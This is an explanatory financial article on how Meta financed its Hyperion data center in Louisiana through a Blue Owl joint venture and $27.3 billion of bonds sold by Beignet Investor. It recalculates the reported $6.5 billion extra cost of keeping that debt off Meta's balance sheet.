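# Meta's $27 billion off-balance-sheet data center debt and its extra cost of about $6.5 billion

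## What did Meta do, and what was reported in February 2026?

Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is building a very large data center campus, Hyperion, in rural Louisiana. In October 2025 it moved the project into a joint venture, and a separate company borrowed about $27 billion to pay for it. Meta owns a fifth of the venture and will rent the buildings, and the borrowing does not count as debt on its balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes. In February 2026 City AM, a London business newspaper, reported in *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* that keeping the debt off the balance sheet adds about $6.5 billion to Meta's financing costs. That figure is an outside estimate and does not come from Meta's accounts.

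City AM did not show how it calculated the figure. A Substack post in *Study* by the pseudonymous writer findvalue23 reaches the same total by taking the gap between the interest rates on the new bonds and on Meta's own, and applying it over 24 years. The newspaper's wording, that Meta "is paying" the money, is slightly misleading because Meta's rent on the campus starts only in 2029, and the $6.5 billion is a total over more than two decades, or about $270 million a year if spread evenly. Meta reported operating income of $22.9 billion for the first three months of 2026, or about $254 million a day, so a year of the extra cost roughly equals one day of operating profit.

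Most of the article was about similar borrowing by other technology companies. City AM described the accounting as legal and disclosed, and found comparable debt behind data centers for Oracle and chips for Elon Musk's xAI. Russ Mould of the investment platform AJ Bell told the paper that such structures "will bring back bad memories for experienced investors", since debt and complexity have fed earlier bubbles. Matt Britzman of Hargreaves Lansdown, another investment platform, was calmer. He said Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend over $600 billion openly in 2026, with combined operating cash flow approaching $700 billion, which makes the off-balance-sheet sums look modest. That is a fair answer to the fear of hidden debt across the sector, but it doesn't address whether Meta got anything worth $6.5 billion.

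### The Hyperion campus

Hyperion is at Holly Ridge, an unincorporated community in Richland Parish in northeastern Louisiana. Meta announced it in December 2024 as a $10 billion project with more than 4 million square feet of floor space. The original site covers 2,250 acres and is nearly five miles long, according to *Meta expands its already massive Louisiana data center project* (Garfinkle, 2026). Meta has since bought about 1,400 acres next to it. The company promises 500 permanent jobs there.

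The 2025 borrowing pays for a phase with a capacity of 2.064 gigawatts, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. One gigawatt is roughly what several hundred thousand homes use. On July 13, 2026, Meta enlarged the plan to more than 5 gigawatts and more than $50 billion, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*. The $27 billion was for the smaller 2025 plan, and Deutscher called the role of Meta's financial partner in the expansion unclear. The site will have up to nine buildings, and the local utility is building ten gas-fired power plants to supply it, according to The Next Web's *Meta's $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana*.

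It also appears to leave out chips, the most expensive things in the buildings. When Meta (2025) announced the venture, it gave approximately $27 billion as the total development cost of "the buildings and long-lived power, cooling, and connectivity infrastructure". Meta did not explicitly exclude chips, but other evidence suggests that bond buyers at Hyperion paid only for the buildings and this infrastructure. In *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), the rating agency Moody's describes the usual pattern for hyperscalers, the few companies that build and run computing facilities on the largest scale. The tenant takes control of a finished data center two or three years after signing and only then invests heavily in processors and related equipment, whose key components last four to six years. The later $50 billion budget also excludes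 chips. Deutscher cites a Bloomberg report that processors and certain related items bring the full price to $250 billion, which would make them four-fifths of the total.

The coverage uses "$27 billion" for two different amounts. One is the development budget in Meta's announcement. The other is the debt, more exactly $27.3 billion, that the separate company Beignet Investor raised by selling bonds.

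### The order of events

- **October 2025.** On October 21 Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, announced the venture, with 80% for the funds and 20% for Meta. Beignet Investor sold its bonds the same month, in what Fortune (2025) called the largest private-debt offering ever.
- **January 2026.** Meta filed its annual report for 2025 on January 29, the date in edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. Its auditor, EY, approved the accounts but singled out the decision to leave the venture's debt out of them as especially challenging to audit, a flag to which IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), a column in a bond-market magazine, drew attention a month later.
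- **February 2026.** City AM published the $6.5 billion figure. On February 23 Moody's warned that the lease commitments hyperscalers report may understate their real exposure. Fortune (2026) covered the warning two days later with Meta as its "striking example", and at the end of the month IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) described a split between Moody's and its rival S&P.
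- **July 2026.** Two weeks after enlarging Hyperion, Meta (2026) announced a second venture on the same 80/20 pattern, this time with BlackRock funds and for a campus in El Paso, Texas.

### Balance sheets, bonds and leases

A balance sheet shows a company's assets on one side and its liabilities (what it owes) plus equity (what is left for the shareholders) on the other. At the end of 2025, Meta had assets of $366.0 billion, liabilities of $148.8 billion and equity of $217.2 billion. Long-term debt made up $58.7 billion of the liabilities.

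An obligation is off balance sheet when a company does not record it among its assets and liabilities, though the notes to the accounts may still describe it, as Meta's do. If Meta had borrowed the $27.3 billion itself, its cash and debt would both have risen by that amount, and its equity would not have changed. But its long-term debt would have been almost 50% higher, at $86.0 billion, and its liabilities would have risen from 41% of assets to 45%. Lenders and shareholders watch ratios like these. In October 2025 alone, Meta secured about $60 billion for data centers, and half of it will not appear on its balance sheet as debt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025).

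A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. The borrower pays fixed yearly interest, called the coupon, and returns the principal by an agreed date. Beignet Investor's bonds have a coupon of 6.58%, so someone who holds $1,000 of them receives $65.80 a year. Interest on the full $27.3 billion is about $1.8 billion a year until the borrower starts to repay principal.

A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets at the price they pay. Beignet Investor sold its bonds at face value, so the yield at first equaled the coupon. Once trading began, the price rose by some 10 points, according to IFR, or from $1,000 to about $1,100. A buyer at the new price still collects $65.80 a year, which is 6.0% of the purchase price. The true yield is even lower because the borrower will repay only $1,000. The price rise doesn't help the borrower, which still pays 6.58% on the original amount.

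The spread is the difference between two yields, and traders measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. findvalue23 puts the yield on Meta's own bonds due in 2053 at 5.44% a year. The 6.58% yield is 114 basis points higher, which adds $11.40 a year for each $1,000 of debt. The $6.5 billion is a spread of about this size multiplied by the amount of debt and the number of years.

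Part of a spread normally reflects the borrower's credit rating, an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to pay in full and on time. S&P's ten highest ratings, from AAA down to BBB-, count as investment grade, and anything lower is high-yield or "junk" debt. S&P rated Beignet Investor's bonds A+, the fifth-highest rating and one notch below Meta's own, according to Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit*. A one-notch difference that high on the scale usually costs a borrower little. But Fortune observed that a yield of 6.58% was closer to junk territory than the rating would suggest, so the rating alone looks like a poor explanation for the extra cost.

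Lifetime interest also depends on when the borrower repays the principal. With an amortizing bond, the borrower repays it in stages and owes interest only on what remains. Suppose a company borrows $1,000 at 6.58% for four years. If it repays everything at the end, it pays $65.80 in interest each year, or $263.20 in total. If it repays $250 at the end of each year, the interest payments are $65.80, $49.35, $32.90 and $16.45, or $164.50 in total, which is more than a third less at the same coupon. Multiplying a rate gap by the full original debt for every year of a bond's life assumes that the borrower repays all the principal at the end.

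A lease is a contract to use property in return for rent. Under US accounting rules, a tenant puts a lease on its balance sheet once it begins, at the present value of the rent, which is the future payments marked down because money later is worth less than money now. The amount depends heavily on how many years the tenant counts as committed. At a discount rate of 5%, rent of $100 a year creates a liability of about $355 if the tenant counts four years and about $1,246 if it counts 20.

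Meta's leases at Hyperion have an initial term of four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. The initial commitment is about $12.3 billion, according to company filings quoted by Moody's. A renewal period counts toward the lease liability only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's treats as a probability above 70%. Meta may end up paying for decades, but City AM's claim that it has really committed to do so overstates the terms of the lease.

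A special purpose vehicle, or SPV, is a company that exists for one narrow job. For example, suppose a retailer wants a $1,000 warehouse. Investors put $100 into a new company, which borrows $900 at 6.58%, builds the warehouse and rents it to the retailer for $90 a year. In the first year, $59 of the rent goes to interest, and $31 is left to repay the loan and reward the investors. The $900 loan stays off the retailer's accounts, provided the accounting rules do not make the retailer include the SPV in them. The lenders have no general claim on the retailer. They depend on the rent and the building, so before lending they will want to know what happens if the retailer leaves.

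Beignet Investor, an SPV on Blue Owl's side of the deal, borrowed the money for Hyperion. The venture owns the campus, and Meta is the tenant. To reassure the lenders, Meta added a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta will make up the shortfall, up to a limit.

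## Who owns, borrows, builds and pays?

Meta is a part-owner of the venture and its only tenant. It also manages the construction and will run the finished property. Most of the money comes from bond buyers and passes through three companies before it reaches a builder. From 2029, Meta's rent should reach the bond buyers through the same three companies.

### The bonds and their buyers

Beignet Investor priced its bonds on October 16, 2025, five days before Meta announced the venture. It borrowed $27.294 billion at a coupon of 6.581% and must repay the last of it by May 30, 2049, according to *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), MTS's compilation of documents and press reports on the deal. The bonds yielded 225 basis points more than US Treasury bonds, the usual benchmark for safe lending in dollars, which implies a Treasury yield of about 4.33%. Meta's own long-dated bonds yielded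 5.44%, about 110 basis points more than Treasuries, so Meta would have paid roughly half of the 225-point premium if it had borrowed under its own name.

The bonds are fully amortizing, so Beignet Investor owes no lump sum at the end. This is rare among investment-grade bonds, whose borrowers usually repay all the principal on the final date. An unnamed buyer quoted by MTS called the amortization "an extremely attractive feature" because principal would come back "even if AI/data centres have issues in the future".

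Beignet Investor sold the bonds privately under Rule 144A, which lets a borrower sell securities to large institutions without registering them with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. It has no duty to register them later. Only qualified institutions can read the offering document, which contains the full leases and the terms of Meta's guarantee. S&P was the only agency to rate the bonds, at A+. *Louisiana Data Centers* (2026) describes the single rating as odd, since an issue of this size commonly has several. The study comes from the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group that has fought the project's power deal.

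Pimco, the bond-management arm of the German insurer Allianz, committed $18 billion, according to Ren in *Big tech's creative financing is fooling no one*. That is about two-thirds of the total, and it earns almost $1.2 billion a year in interest. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to Goldman in *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (2025). Together, the two firms took more than three-quarters of the bonds.

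A Morgan Stanley banker spoke of "a low double-digit number of investors", but the Alliance for Affordable Energy counted 116 management firms and 384 funds. Both counts can be right, because a manager can split one purchase among dozens of funds and holders can resell to other institutions. BlackRock has 64 of the funds, Allianz 61 and the insurer Prudential Financial 52. Some are ordinary bond funds open to individual savers, although the sale was legally private.

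Although a company on Blue Owl's side is the legal borrower, Meta seems to have started the search for lenders. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (September 2025) described Meta turning to lenders and a "heated bidding war" among them. Morgan Stanley ran the bond sale and was Meta's exclusive financial adviser. Wirz's Wall Street Journal article *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street* credited the bank with the plan to have someone other than Meta borrow the money.

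### Which company borrowed the money

Many accounts, including Wirz's and Goldman's, treat Beignet Investor as the joint venture itself. *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC* (Miller, 2026), which a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice filed with Louisiana's utility regulator, does the same. IFR also read a passage about the venture in Meta's annual report as describing Beignet Investor. If they were right, Meta would own a fifth of the company that owes the $27.3 billion.

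In its quarterly report for the start of 2026, Meta describes a 20% interest in a venture that is developing the campus. An ownership chart from S&P and the Financial Times, reproduced by the Alliance for Affordable Energy, identifies that venture as Project Beignet Holdings. A separate company with a similar name, Beignet Investor, owns the other 80% and issued the bonds.

Other descriptions of the deal agree with the chart. S&P Global Ratings said Beignet Investor borrowed "to finance its partnership with Meta", which fits a partner in the venture rather than the venture itself. Milbank (2025), the law firm that advised Morgan Stanley, described a bond offering by Blue Owl's funds to raise capital to invest in the venture. Ren called Beignet Investor a vehicle with a majority interest in the venture.

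| Company | Owner | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Beignet Pledgor | Blue Owl funds | Owns Beignet Investor |
| Beignet Investor | Beignet Pledgor | Issued the bonds and owns 80% of the venture |
| Project Beignet Holdings (the venture) | Beignet Investor 80%, Meta 20% | Owns Laidley |
| Laidley | The venture | Owns the campus, collects the rent and buys the power |
| Pelican Leap | Meta | Rents the campus from Laidley |

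Meta appears to hold its 20% through one more subsidiary, Iris Crossing.

The distinction matters to the bondholders because their claim is on Beignet Investor, whose main long-term asset is its share of the venture. Cash normally reaches Beignet Investor only after Laidley and the venture have paid their bills, including those from contractors and the power company. The name Beignet Pledgor suggests that this company pledged its ownership of Beignet Investor as collateral. Such a pledge is common in project finance and lets lenders take over the borrower if it defaults.

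Laidley dates from March 2024, before the rest of the deal. As a Meta subsidiary, it began construction and signed the electricity contract with the local utility, Entergy Louisiana. When Meta moved Laidley into the venture, the contract went with it, so the utility's customer is now a company in which Meta has only a minority interest. Miller points out that Beignet Investor registered in Delaware on August 20, 2025, the day Louisiana's regulator approved the power plants for the campus. Preparations for the new structure had therefore begun before the public announcement in October, though the date doesn't prove that Meta misled anyone.

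### The cash at closing

Meta said Blue Owl's funds paid about $7 billion in cash into the venture when the deal closed. Press reports gave much lower figures. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025) put the equity at about $2.5 billion, and Wirz wrote that Blue Owl invested about $3 billion for its 80% stake.

The $2.5 billion to $3 billion is the funds' own money, while the $7 billion is everything Blue Owl's side put into the venture at closing, including money from the bonds. Meta disclosed that debt would supply part of the capital Blue Owl raised, and *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta*, published by Blue Owl's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, describes the funding in almost the same words. By these figures, bond buyers provided $4 billion to $4.5 billion of the $7 billion.

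MTS counts the full $7 billion as equity on top of the $27.3 billion of debt, which makes the deal look less reliant on debt than it is. The Alliance for Affordable Energy also treats it as equity and notes that one Blue Owl fund had raised exactly $7 billion, but the match is probably a coincidence. With equity of $2.5 billion to $3 billion, Beignet Investor borrowed between $9 and $11 for every dollar its owners put in.

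Meta contributed land and unfinished construction to the venture, which paid it about $3 billion. Meta has not published a separate value for its contribution. If Blue Owl's $7 billion was proportionate to its 80% share, Meta's 20% was worth $1.75 billion after the payout. Adding back the $3 billion gives a contribution of about $4.75 billion. Wirz puts Meta's stake at $1.3 billion, which implies a contribution of about $4.3 billion. Meta valued the stake at $1.83 billion at the end of 2025 and $2.37 billion three months later. Either estimate is compatible with those figures, since Meta may have added money after closing.

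Meta therefore received the $3 billion mostly for selling work it had already paid for. MTS estimates that the land and early work had cost only $2 billion to $3 billion and concludes that Meta began the project with cash in hand. That conclusion seems to overstate how well Meta did if the assets were worth more than $4 billion. Still, Meta recovered a large part of its early spending in cash, and about $4 billion of Blue Owl's contribution stayed in the venture for construction.

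### Why the loan is larger than 80% of the cost

Meta and Beignet Investor each promised to pay their share of about $27 billion in development costs. Beignet Investor's 80% share is $21.6 billion, but it raised about $30 billion by borrowing $27.3 billion and taking equity from Blue Owl. That is more than $8 billion above its share.

Interest during construction probably explains most of the difference. The bonds accrue about $1.8 billion of interest a year from October 2025, but Meta pays no rent until 2029. Interest up to the start of 2029 comes to roughly $5.8 billion, close to the gap between the $27.3 billion loan and the $21.6 billion share. This is an inference from the dates and amounts, because Meta's announcement doesn't break down how Beignet Investor will spend the money. These interest payments would leave $2.4 billion to $2.9 billion for fees, reserves and any interest due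 in 2029 before the rent arrives.

If that is right, about a fifth of the borrowing will go back to the bondholders as interest. Borrowing everything at the outset has a further cost. After the $7 billion payment, Beignet Investor should have had about $23 billion left to pay out as construction advanced. It can invest that money, but safe investments earn less than the 6.58% it pays on its bonds. At the Treasury yield of about 4.33%, the shortfall would be about $500 million over a full year, though it shrinks as Beignet pays the builders.

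### Construction, delays and overruns

Meta manages the construction for the venture. The chart from S&P and the Financial Times shows general contractors working under guaranteed-maximum-price contracts. Under these contracts, the builder charges its costs up to a ceiling and normally absorbs anything above it. The ceiling usually rises if the owner changes the design, so it protects the owner less while plans are still changing.

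The venture pays any costs that the builders don't cover. Meta funds 20% of its $27 billion budget and Beignet Investor funds 80%. Neither Meta's announcement nor its quarterly note on the venture specifies who pays if costs exceed that budget.

The quarterly note suggests that Meta owes the venture only its one-fifth share. Meta put its maximum possible loss from the venture at $45.99 billion at the end of March 2026. That sum includes its $2.37 billion stake, $12.31 billion of rent and about $28 billion for its guarantee of the campus's value. The remaining $3.3 billion or so is Meta's estimate of what it still has to pay into the venture. Its unpaid share of the $27 billion budget is about $3.0 billion, assuming the value of its stake roughly equals what it has paid in. The two amounts are close, so the estimate leaves little room for a promise to cover large overruns, though Meta might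 have such an obligation and expect it to cost nothing.

Meta runs the construction, but the bondholders' borrower pays most of the cost, so the bondholders have a reason to care about the building contracts. Meta needs the buildings, though, and would have a strong practical reason to help finish them even without a legal duty.

Meta seems to carry more of the risk of delay. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Clifford Chance, which worked on the financing, gives Hyperion as an example of a deal with a "date-certain lease". In such a lease, rent normally starts on a fixed date whether or not the landlord has finished the building. Under those terms, if a building at Hyperion were six months late, Meta would pay rent for space it couldn't use, and the bondholders would still be paid on time.

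Meta's own descriptions are less definite. Meta wrote in its announcement that the leases cover the campus "once construction is complete", and wrote in its quarterly report only that they will begin in 2029. Neither statement rules out rent starting on a fixed date. The bonds' high rating also suggests that bondholders carry little of the risk of late completion, because Clifford Chance reports that agencies give a bond a lower rating when its holders bear that risk.

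A delay in getting electricity could be as serious as a delay in construction, since a tenant can't use a data center without power. Clifford Chance calls power the main risk in the data center business and advises landlords not to let a tenant end the lease over a shortage. The offering document should cover how Meta's leases handle a shortage, but outsiders cannot check it.

### One year's rent

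Meta has committed to pay $12.31 billion in rent over the four-year initial term, an average of $3.08 billion a year. The formal tenant is its subsidiary Pelican Leap. According to Miller, Meta guarantees the rent because a shell company's promise would be worth little on its own.

Pelican Leap pays the rent to Laidley. The leases are triple-net, according to MTS, so the tenant also pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance. Clifford Chance explains that this makes rent "fixed" and "bond-like", because an expensive repair does not reduce the money available to lenders. Laidley also has to pay Entergy for power. A consultant's testimony attached to Miller's motion cites S&P as saying that Meta's payments will cover these operating costs too. The calculation below assumes that Meta covers them on top of the $3.08 billion.

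Laidley passes what remains to the venture, which distributes it to its two owners. The exact rules for dividing the cash are not public. If the split follows ownership, Meta gets a fifth of its own rent back as an owner, and Beignet Investor receives $2.46 billion. MTS reports an estimate that Beignet Investor's income will be about 1.12 times its payments on the bonds, which would put those payments at $2.20 billion. With the full debt still outstanding, the first year would look roughly like this:

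| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rent from Pelican Leap to Laidley | $3.08 billion |
| Venture to Meta (20%) | $0.62 billion |
| Venture to Beignet Investor (80%) | $2.46 billion |
| Beignet Investor to bondholders, interest | $1.80 billion |
| Beignet Investor to bondholders, principal | $0.40 billion |
| Left for Blue Owl's funds | $0.26 billion |

Someone with $1,000 of the bonds would receive about $66 in interest and $15 of principal that year. The next year's interest would be about $1 lower because the debt would have shrunk.

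These figures are illustrative and can't apply for the whole life of the bonds. If Beignet Investor paid a constant $2.20 billion a year from 2029, it would still owe money after 2049. Equal payments over 20 years would have to be about $2.5 billion a year, which would use up its entire 80% share of the rent and leave nothing for Blue Owl. The rent probably rises over time, as in many data center leases, or the venture sends Beignet Investor more than 80% of the cash.

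The $0.26 billion left for Blue Owl would be a return of roughly 9% to 11% a year on $2.5 billion to $3 billion of equity. That is well above the bond's coupon, as it should be when the owner is paid last. But Meta's guarantee also protects part of Blue Owl's investment, so its funds take less risk than owners usually do. Alexey Teplukhin, a managing director at Blue Owl, described the aim to Wirz as "a fixed-income risk with an equity-like return".

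## Where does the $6.5 billion come from, and does it hold up?

Only one published calculation, by findvalue23, produces City AM's $6.5 billion. It rounds the gap between the data center debt's 6.58% coupon and the 5.44% yield on Meta's 2053 bonds to 1 percentage point, then multiplies that by $27 billion and by the 24 years to 2049. The result is $6.48 billion.

No earlier or more authoritative source for the figure has turned up in Meta's announcement, on S&P's page about its rating or in the trade press. City AM may have taken it from the post. Both pieces mention Hyperion alongside the same two deals, Oracle's $38 billion of data center loans and xAI's $20 billion chip financing, but these were the best-known examples, so any journalist could have chosen them independently. The newspaper could also have calculated the figure itself. Ren's column, carried by Advisor Perspectives in November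 2025, had put the coupon about one percentage point above that on Meta's bonds of similar length, and multiplying one point by the debt and the term gives about $6.5 billion. This match is the only evidence that the press figure came from that calculation.

### Rounding and repayment

The one-line calculation contains two errors with opposite effects on the estimate. The first is rounding the gap of 1.14 percentage points down to 1, which makes the cost too low. With the exact gap, the extra interest on $27.3 billion is $311 million a year, or $7.5 billion over 24 years.

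Assuming the whole debt stays outstanding until 2049 overstates the extra cost, because the bonds amortize. Outsiders don't have the repayment schedule, so a better estimate needs an assumption. Suppose Beignet Investor pays only interest until June 2029 and then makes 20 equal yearly payments, the last in May 2049. The pseudonymous newsletter writer High Yield Harry, summarizing S&P's analysis in *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*, describes a similar schedule, in which Meta's rent starts on June 1, 2029, and pays off the debt in quarterly installments through 2049. Yearly payments simplify the calculation, and quarterly ones would lower the estimate by only about $0.1 billion.

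Each payment would be $2.49 billion, and the first would cover $1.80 billion of interest and $0.70 billion of principal. After ten payments, Beignet Investor would still owe $17.9 billion, and the extra interest caused by the 1.14-point gap would have fallen from $311 million a year to $204 million. In the final year it would be $27 million. The extra interest would total about $5.0 billion, including $1.1 billion that builds up before the rent starts.

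That total assumes both loans repay principal on the same schedule. A cheaper loan would more likely have its own fixed annual payment. At 5.44%, that payment would be $2.27 billion, or about $220 million less, and the borrower would pay off principal slightly faster in the early years. The difference over 20 years is $4.4 billion, and adding the $1.1 billion from the construction period brings the extra cost to $5.5 billion.

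Neither total accounts for Meta paying most of the money far in the future. If Meta can borrow at 5.44%, $100 due in 20 years is equivalent to about $35 today. Discounted at that rate to October 2025, the extra cost is about $3.2 billion. This figure is the same for both repayment patterns, because any loan at 5.44% is worth exactly its principal when discounted at 5.44%. That makes it more reliable than the undiscounted totals, and it is the right figure to compare with any benefit Meta received at closing. Because businesses can deduct both rent and interest, the after-tax cost to Meta's shareholders would be roughly $2.5 billion at the 21% federal rate.

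### Which of Meta's bonds is a fair comparison?

The 2053 bonds are an imperfect comparison because Meta repays all their principal at the end, about 28 years after the Hyperion deal. Under the level-payment assumption, the average dollar of Beignet Investor's debt stays outstanding for only about 16 years. Lenders usually ask for a higher yield on longer loans, so Meta could probably have borrowed for 16 years at less than 5.44%, which would make the true gap wider than 1.14 points.

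Traders get around the problem by comparing each bond with a Treasury bond of similar length. On October 30, 2025, two weeks after Beignet Investor priced its debt, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds under its own name. According to The DESK's *Origination*, Meta paid 78 basis points over Treasuries for 10 years, 88 for 20 years, 98 for 30 years and 110 for 40 years. Beignet Investor paid 225, or 137 more than Meta paid on its 20-year bonds.

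On this evidence, Meta's own premium was also smaller than the roughly 110 basis points you get by subtracting the 4.33% Treasury yield used in Beignet Investor's pricing from Meta's 5.44%. Traders compare a bond due in 2053 with a 30-year Treasury, which evidently yielded more than 4.33%.

Even 137 basis points may be a little low, since Meta's borrowing costs had risen during the month. PitchBook reported that Meta's 5.40% bonds due in 2054 were trading at 94 basis points over Treasuries around the time of the sale, after widening by 20 points in October. Diameter Capital Partners' *4Q25 Quarterly Letter* (2026) puts the gap at roughly 150 basis points, compared with Meta bonds of equivalent duration, a measure of how long investors wait for their money on average. That is close to what the market data imply for mid-October, though Diameter is an investment firm whose hedge fund bought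 a large amount of the Hyperion bonds, and it has an interest in making the purchase look shrewd to its clients.

The table compares the published figure with new calculations that use the different assumptions. All amounts are in billions of dollars. The last four rows assume interest-only payments until mid-2029 and repayment over the following 20 years. In each of these rows, the discount rate is the assumed rate at which Meta could have borrowed.

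| Assumptions | Gap (points) | Total extra cost | Value in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| findvalue23: full $27 billion for 24 years | 1.00 | 6.5 | – |
| The same without rounding, on $27.3 billion | 1.14 | 7.5 | – |
| Amortizing debt, 2053 bonds as yardstick | 1.14 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Level-payment loan at 5.44% instead | 1.14 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
| Amortizing debt, Meta's 20-year bonds of October 2025 | 1.37 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
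| Amortizing debt, Diameter's gap | 1.50 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

City AM's figure is close to the estimates that use better benchmarks, but largely by luck, because it combines a gap that is too small with a balance that is too large. $6.5 billion is plausible as a total of future payments, but it is too high by half or more as a measure of what the choice cost Meta in 2025 dollars.

The repayment schedule remains the largest unknown. Diameter put the average life of the debt at about 20 years, not 16. If that is right, Beignet Investor repays most of the principal late, and the extra interest would be $6.2 billion with a gap of 1.14 points or $8.2 billion with a gap of 1.50. MTS gives an average life of 23.6 years, but that is the time from the sale to the final payment date, and debt repaid in stages must have a shorter average life.

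### Could Meta have borrowed another $27 billion at its usual rate?

All these calculations assume that Meta could have sold another $27 billion of its own bonds without paying a higher yield. That is generous, because a company selling more bonds must persuade existing holders to buy more or find new buyers, and either can require a higher yield.

Investors placed orders of $125 billion for the October 30 bonds, which let Meta raise the size of the sale by $5 billion, according to 9fin. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $30 Billion of Bonds as AI Frenzy Fuels Record Orders* (2025) reports that it was the largest corporate bond sale of the year. Taken at face value, the unfilled orders would have covered Hyperion three times over, but investors often ask for more bonds than they want because they expect to receive only part of their order, and they can drop out if the yield falls. Ren gives the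 example of Amazon, whose investors withdrew 40% of their orders for a $15 billion sale that November when the final yield disappointed them.

Bond prices are better evidence than orders. The spread on Meta's 2054 bonds widened by 10 basis points on the day PitchBook described. If borrowing another $27 billion had raised Meta's rate by 20 basis points, the Hyperion loan would have cost about $0.9 billion more over its life than the table assumes, and the extra cost of going through Beignet Investor would have been that much smaller. Meta would also have paid the higher rate on the other $30 billion it borrowed that month, adding $60 million a year.

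With a gap of 1.37 points, Beignet Investor's debt costs about $374 million a year more than the same amount of Meta's own bonds would while the full amount is outstanding. If Meta had instead sold all $57 billion itself in October 2025, its spread on the whole amount would have had to rise by 65 basis points for that to be as expensive. Nothing in the October trading suggests a rise of that size.

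Investors did not treat Beignet Investor's debt as separate from Meta's. Ren reported that Meta's bonds sold off shortly after the Hyperion deal because managers such as Pimco regarded Beignet Investor as a Meta subsidiary in practice. They had bought billions of dollars of Beignet Investor's bonds, so they had to sell some of their Meta holdings to limit their total exposure. Borrowing through Beignet Investor therefore still used up some of the demand for Meta's debt, and Meta bore part of the crowding cost on top of the higher coupon. This weakens the argument that using a separate borrower protected the price of Meta's own bonds.

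Investor demand for Meta's debt weakened in later sales but did not run out. In April 2026 Meta sold another $25 billion of bonds, and orders peaked at $96 billion. Nearly all of the six parts carried higher risk premiums than in October, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026). In November 2026 the company borrowed €9 billion in its first euro sale and drew €53 billion of orders, as Rijo reported in *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (2026). The interest comes to about €479 million a year, an average of 5.3%. Those rates are a poor benchmark for Hyperion because the currency and year are different, but the sale shows that Meta could still raise large sums in its own name after adding $55 billion of dollar bonds in the meantime.

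Most likely, Meta could have borrowed the $27 billion itself at a rate a few tenths of a percentage point above what it was paying. That higher rate would reduce the $6.5 billion extra cost by perhaps a fifth.

### Costs that the interest gap leaves out

Fees are the least important omission. The amounts are not public, but Meta also pays banks to sell its ordinary bonds, so only the difference in fees adds to the extra cost. If fees on the Hyperion sale were one percentage point higher, which would be a lot for highly rated debt, the difference would be $273 million.

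Idle cash adds somewhat to the cost. Meta could have borrowed in stages, whereas Beignet Investor holds its unspent money in Treasuries that mature as construction advances, according to High Yield Harry. If the roughly $23 billion left after closing is spent evenly until mid-2029, the average balance is $11.5 billion. Borrowing that much even at Meta's own rate of 5.44% and holding it in Treasuries at 4.33% would cost about $0.5 billion over the period. This is in addition to the interest gap, which is already calculated in the table on the full loan from the first day.

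Blue Owl's return is the largest of the measurable items. Its funds put in $2.45 billion, according to High Yield Harry. MTS reports that Blue Owl's digital infrastructure strategy targets a return of 10% to 12% a year, or about $245 million to $294 million on that investment. If Meta had borrowed the $2.45 billion at 5.44%, the interest would have been $133 million a year. The funds' money costs Meta roughly $110 million to $160 million a year more than debt would. Over 20 years, the difference comes to $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion if the capital stays in throughout, or $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion in October 2025 money.

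Part of this cost pays for Blue Owl's funds to take losses before the bondholders do, a risk Meta would have carried itself if it had borrowed the whole amount. Neither City AM nor findvalue23 counted the cost, which is large enough to offset most of the correction for repayment.

If Meta had financed Hyperion with its own bonds, it would also own the entire campus once it had repaid them. Under the venture it owns 20%, unless the private agreements let it buy the rest. Nobody can know what the campus will be worth in 2049, but if it were worth $5 billion, for example, Blue Owl's share would be $4 billion, equivalent to about $1.1 billion in October 2025. That amount can't simply be added to the funds' yearly return, because investors who expect to own something valuable at the end will accept less cash along the way. If the campus is worth little by then, Meta won't lose much by not owning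 the rest.

### How the cost reaches Meta

Meta pays the extra interest through its rent, which has to be large enough to pay the bondholders. The leases are private, so nobody outside the deal can identify the part of the rent that covers the extra interest.

With a level payment, the higher rate adds about $220 million a year to what Beignet Investor owes. Beignet Investor owns 80% of the venture, so if the venture pays out cash in line with ownership, it must distribute $276 million for Beignet Investor to receive $220 million. The rent has to rise by the full $276 million, or about 9% of the $3.08 billion average rent. Meta gets $55 million of that back as the owner of the other 20%, so its net cost is still about $220 million.

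Beignet Investor owes about $6.5 billion of interest during construction, between October 2025 and June 2029, and appears to be paying it largely out of the borrowed money. Meta therefore pays for that interest later, through rent that must cover a bigger loan. At 5.44%, interest during construction would have been lower, so a loan of about $25.9 billion would have left the same amount for building. Level payments on that loan would be $2.16 billion a year, $337 million less than the $2.49 billion on the actual debt. Over 20 years the difference is $6.7 billion.

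Counting the cash as it leaves Meta's accounts therefore gives a total slightly above the newspaper's figure, even when the 2053 bonds are the benchmark. Discounted to October 2025, that total is $3.3 billion, almost the same as before. Delaying a payment increases the total but barely changes its present value, so an undiscounted total over 25 years is a poor headline figure.

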